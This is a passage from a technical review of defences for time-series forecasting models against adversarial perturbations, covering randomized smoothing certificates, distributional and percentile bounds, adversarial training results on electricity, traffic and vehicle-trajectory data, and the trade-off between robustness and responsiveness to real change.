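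These certificates depend on estimates from samples, and the formulas for the error in those estimates are approximate. On the digits, projected gradient descent found a perturbation inside the certified radius for 2 of 100 images, which is within the failure rate that Zhang and Frank allowed. For most of the others, it needed a perturbation two to five times the certified radius. The certificate also covers only how much the model's prediction can change, not whether it is accurate, so a forecast that is 3 gigawatts too high can still have a large certified radius.

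### Bounds on a whole distribution

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines what a certificate could mean for a forecast given as a distribution. It compares two forecasts by their Wasserstein distance, the average gap between matching quantiles. If a perturbation raises every quantile of tomorrow's demand by 0.5 gigawatts, the distance is 0.5. Under the paper's definition, a forecaster is robust if every perturbation smaller than η keeps this distance below a chosen limit at each step of the horizon.

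To smooth a forecaster such as DeepAR, they add fresh noise to the input record before drawing each sample path. Let G(r) be the probability, under the smoothed forecast, that the next value is at most r. For very small perturbations, the Wasserstein distance divided by the norm of the perturbation is at most

(1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

where φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit is s/σ. The trend forecaster, smoothed with σ = 0.1, has s = 1.49. Its limit is therefore 14.9 gigawatts per unit of perturbation, and a linear model with those weights can in fact move that far.

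The theorem holds only as the perturbation shrinks to zero. A corollary covers perturbations of any size and horizons of several steps, if the model rarely makes extreme forecasts. Its constant depends on σ and on how rare those forecasts are, and Yoon and colleagues give no simple formula for it.

Liu and colleagues, whose attack alters related series and leaves the target series alone, proved a bound for several series at once:

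|G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ (√d/σ) · ‖δ‖

G and G_δ are the cumulative distribution functions of the smoothed forecast before and after the attack, and d is the number of series. The bound holds at every r and for perturbations of any size. With d = 10 and σ = 0.1, a perturbation of norm 0.01 gives a bound of 0.32. If the original forecast gave a 50% chance of demand staying below 30 gigawatts, the attacked forecast could give anywhere from 18% to 82%. Above a norm of about 0.032, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, since two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

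Much of this looseness comes from the last step of the proof, which multiplies the length of the perturbation by the typical length of the noise. Noise gets longer as the number of series grows, but only its component in the direction of δ matters, and the size of that component does not depend on d. A general result on smoothed functions that Cohen and colleagues quote in a footnote leads to a bound without d:

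|G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1

| Norm of the perturbation | Bound by Liu and colleagues (d = 10, σ = 0.1) | Bound without d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.032 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 0.87 |

Even the better bound is too weak for the attacks in their experiments. They scaled the noise to each reading, so σ = 0.1 meant noise of about 10%. The attacker could change a reading by half the largest value in the record, which is at least 50% of any reading. A single change of that size gives a bound of 0.99, so the theorem does not explain any protection that smoothing gave the model in those experiments.

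A limit on probabilities also does not limit how far the forecast moves. A gap of 0.04 allows 4% of the probability to shift from 30 gigawatts to 300. Smoothing can narrow the gap just by spreading out the forecast. Without noise, the trend forecaster outputs a single number, so any shift produces a gap of 1. With σ = 0.1, its forecast has a standard deviation of 1.49 gigawatts. An attacker with ε = 0.1 still moves the centre by 2.1 gigawatts, but the distributions before and after the attack now overlap, so the gap is only 0.52. The Wasserstein distance is 2.1 with or without noise, which makes it the better measure for an operator who cares how many gigawatts the forecast moves.

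### Percentiles and anomaly detectors

*Fortifying Time Series*, by Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, certifies anomaly detectors, which score each window of a series and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score is a number, as in forecasting, but the threshold converts it into one of two classes, alarm or no alarm.

Scores can be extreme, so the method takes a percentile of the scores on noisy copies instead of their mean. For any perturbation of norm up to r, the p-th percentile after the attack must lie between two percentiles of the original scores:

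Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

For the median and r = σ, these bounds are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If both lie on the same side of the threshold, no such perturbation can switch the alarm on or off.

The same limits would apply to a forecaster that outputs the median over noisy copies of its input. For the trend forecaster with σ = 0.1, the median stays between 5.5 and 8.5 gigawatts under a perturbation of norm 0.1. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model and is in the units of the forecast. But the operator still has to judge whether a range of 3 gigawatts is tolerable, whereas for an anomaly detector the alarm threshold already defines what is tolerable.

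*Fortifying Time Series* then converts r into a limit on dynamic time warping distance, because a slight delay can produce a large norm without changing the meaning of a series. Let V be the overall amount by which readings differ from others close to them in time, and M the largest such difference at one moment. The certified warping distance is

√(M² + r² − V²) − M if r > V, and otherwise 0

If each of 24 readings differs from its neighbours by up to 0.1, then M = 0.1 and V = 0.49. A radius of 0.6 then certifies a warping distance of 0.26, but a radius of 0.4 certifies none. The certificate is therefore weakest for series that change quickly. Under attacks that use warping distance, the method raised detection scores (F1) by up to 18.7% compared with an ordinary smoothing certificate.

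### Noise as a practical defence

Yoon and colleagues also tested smoothing against the attack by Dang-Nhu and colleagues, using DeepAR models that forecast exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and daily series from the M4 competition. In most cases smoothing reduced the error under medium and large attacks, though it sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under small ones. Training the model on noisy records helped more at every attack size and tended to improve ordinary forecasts as well. However, this training provides no certificate unless the user also smooths the forecasts.

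Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, applied smoothing to models that forecast where a nearby vehicle will go. They averaged forecasts over 20 noisy versions of the vehicle's past path. One version adds noise to the recorded positions, which can produce paths that no car could drive. The other adds noise to the vehicle's controls, such as its acceleration, and recomputes the path. The table gives the average error in metres on recordings from German roundabouts. The attacker could shift the path by up to 0.25 metres, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 metres.

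| Model and defence | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, none | 0.116 | 4.989 |
| Trajectron++, noise on positions | 0.341 | 1.405 |
| Trajectron++, noise on controls | 0.533 | 2.822 |
| Trajectron++, noise on controls, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 |
| ADAPT, none | 0.537 | 0.655 |
| ADAPT, noise on positions | 1.504 | 1.582 |
| ADAPT, noise on controls | 0.494 | 0.541 |

For Trajectron++, the best of these defences cut the error under attack by a factor of ten but tripled the error without an attack. ADAPT was hardly vulnerable, and adding noise to its positions harmed its forecasts far more than the attack did. Adding noise to its controls improved its forecasts both with and without an attack. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing need not reduce ordinary accuracy, except for Trajectron++ on these recordings. A developer would evidently have to test each kind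 of noise on each model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also gives no certified guarantee, but it prepares the model for perturbations chosen by an attacker instead of random ones. It applies the minimax problem that Mądry and colleagues set out for classifiers, with squared error as the loss. The inner step perturbs the input series to increase the current model's error, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters to forecast the true future from the perturbed series.

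Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, tried this with the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, along with a method that hardens the network's weights layer by layer. One LSTM forecast the French household's daily electricity use, and another estimated how many days a hard disk had left before it failed. After the defences, RMSE fell by 72.41% on the electricity data and 94.81% on the disk data. On the disk data, the undefended model's error under attack was therefore about 19 times the defended model's, so the figure depends heavily on the strength of the attack. The defence also relied on the developer knowing which kind of perturbation to train on.

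Liu and colleagues train the forecaster against their own probabilistic attack, which is trained alongside it. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the attack's parameters to increase the squared distance between sampled forecasts and the true future. The second updates the forecaster's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the true future after the attack. The simulated attack alters about five series on average and has no information about which series a real attacker would target.

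The table gives the average quantile loss for DeepVAR when the deterministic attack altered nine series.

| Data | No attack, undefended | No attack, minimax | Attack, undefended | Attack, smoothing | Attack, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.2283 | 0.1837 | 0.4635 | 0.4240 | 0.1970 |
| Electricity | 0.2853 | 0.2154 | 0.8282 | 0.8327 | 0.7503 |
| New York taxis | 1.2135 | 1.0447 | 2.5605 | 2.5422 | 2.2374 |
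| Wikipedia page views | 0.1645 | 0.2331 | 0.6276 | 0.4451 | 0.2185 |

On the traffic data, minimax training reduced the loss under attack from 0.4635 to 0.1970, which is lower than the undefended model's loss without an attack. On the electricity data, it reduced the loss under attack only from 0.8282 to 0.7503, and the defended model was probably no more robust. The attack added 0.535 to its loss, compared with 0.543 for the undefended model, so almost all of the improvement came from better forecasts without an attack.

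Other results in the appendix are less favourable, and no defence was best in every test. Under the same attack, the defended electricity model had a higher average relative forecast error than the undefended one, at 1.25 compared with 1.01. Results varied so much between samples that neither difference on the electricity data is reliable. With Informer, a transformer that outputs single values, minimax training on the traffic data raised the squared error under attack from 1.31 to 2.18, while smoothing lowered it to 0.81.

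Anand and Pappas train a forecaster against an attacker who must avoid setting off the operator's alarm. They treat the problem as a game in which the operator commits to a forecaster and the attacker then responds. Their method first finds undetected attacks on the current forecaster, then continues training it on the altered records paired with the true future values. The method lowered the mean absolute error under attack by up to 10%.

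### Robustness and real change

Making image classifiers robust also reduces their accuracy, as the ImageNet figures show. But the loss is more serious in forecasting, because a small change in demand that the model doesn't respond to may be the start of a large one.

Demand has risen from 4.8 to 5.0 gigawatts in an hour. Suppose the rise is real and continues at the same rate, so that demand reaches 7.0 gigawatts in ten hours. The table compares a forecaster that extends the trend with one that repeats the last reading.

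| Forecaster | Error, no attack | Worst error, ε = 0.05 | Worst error, ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the trend | 0 | 1.05 | 2.52 |
| Repeats the last reading | 2.0 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

In the worst case, extending the trend is better than ignoring it when the attacker has the smaller budget, but worse when the attacker has the larger one. The change happens at ε = 0.1, where an attacker can hide the whole rise by adding 0.1 to the earlier reading and subtracting 0.1 from the later one. Adversarial training with a budget above 0.1 would push a model towards ignoring hourly changes of 0.2, whether or not they are real.

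Clean error does not always reveal this, because it averages over many ordinary hours and sudden changes are rare. When it rises noticeably after adversarial training, as it did by about a fifth for the wind power model of Germany, the model may have become less responsive in general. Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern when they tested 21 forecasters against sensor and system faults. The rankings by clean accuracy and by robustness had a correlation of −0.544, and the three most robust models, all older recurrent or convolutional designs, ranked only 12th, 14th and 16th on clean data. Part of this pattern comes from measuring robustness by the relative rise in error. But a model that makes little use of recent readings would also be inaccurate and hard to disturb.

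In one of their tests, Yoon and colleagues add a new reading to the record, set between a tenth of its true value and ten times it, and compare the new forecast with the one the model made before the reading arrived. A smaller difference counts as better, so a forecaster that ignored every new reading would get a perfect score. This scoring is reasonable if the reading is false, but if a heatwave really had doubled demand, an operator would want the forecast to change. A more informative test would include real jumps as well as false ones and compare every forecast with what happened next.

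Researchers have barely begun to work on defences for large pretrained forecasters. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training, detection and certificates to later research, and call balancing robustness and accuracy a key challenge.
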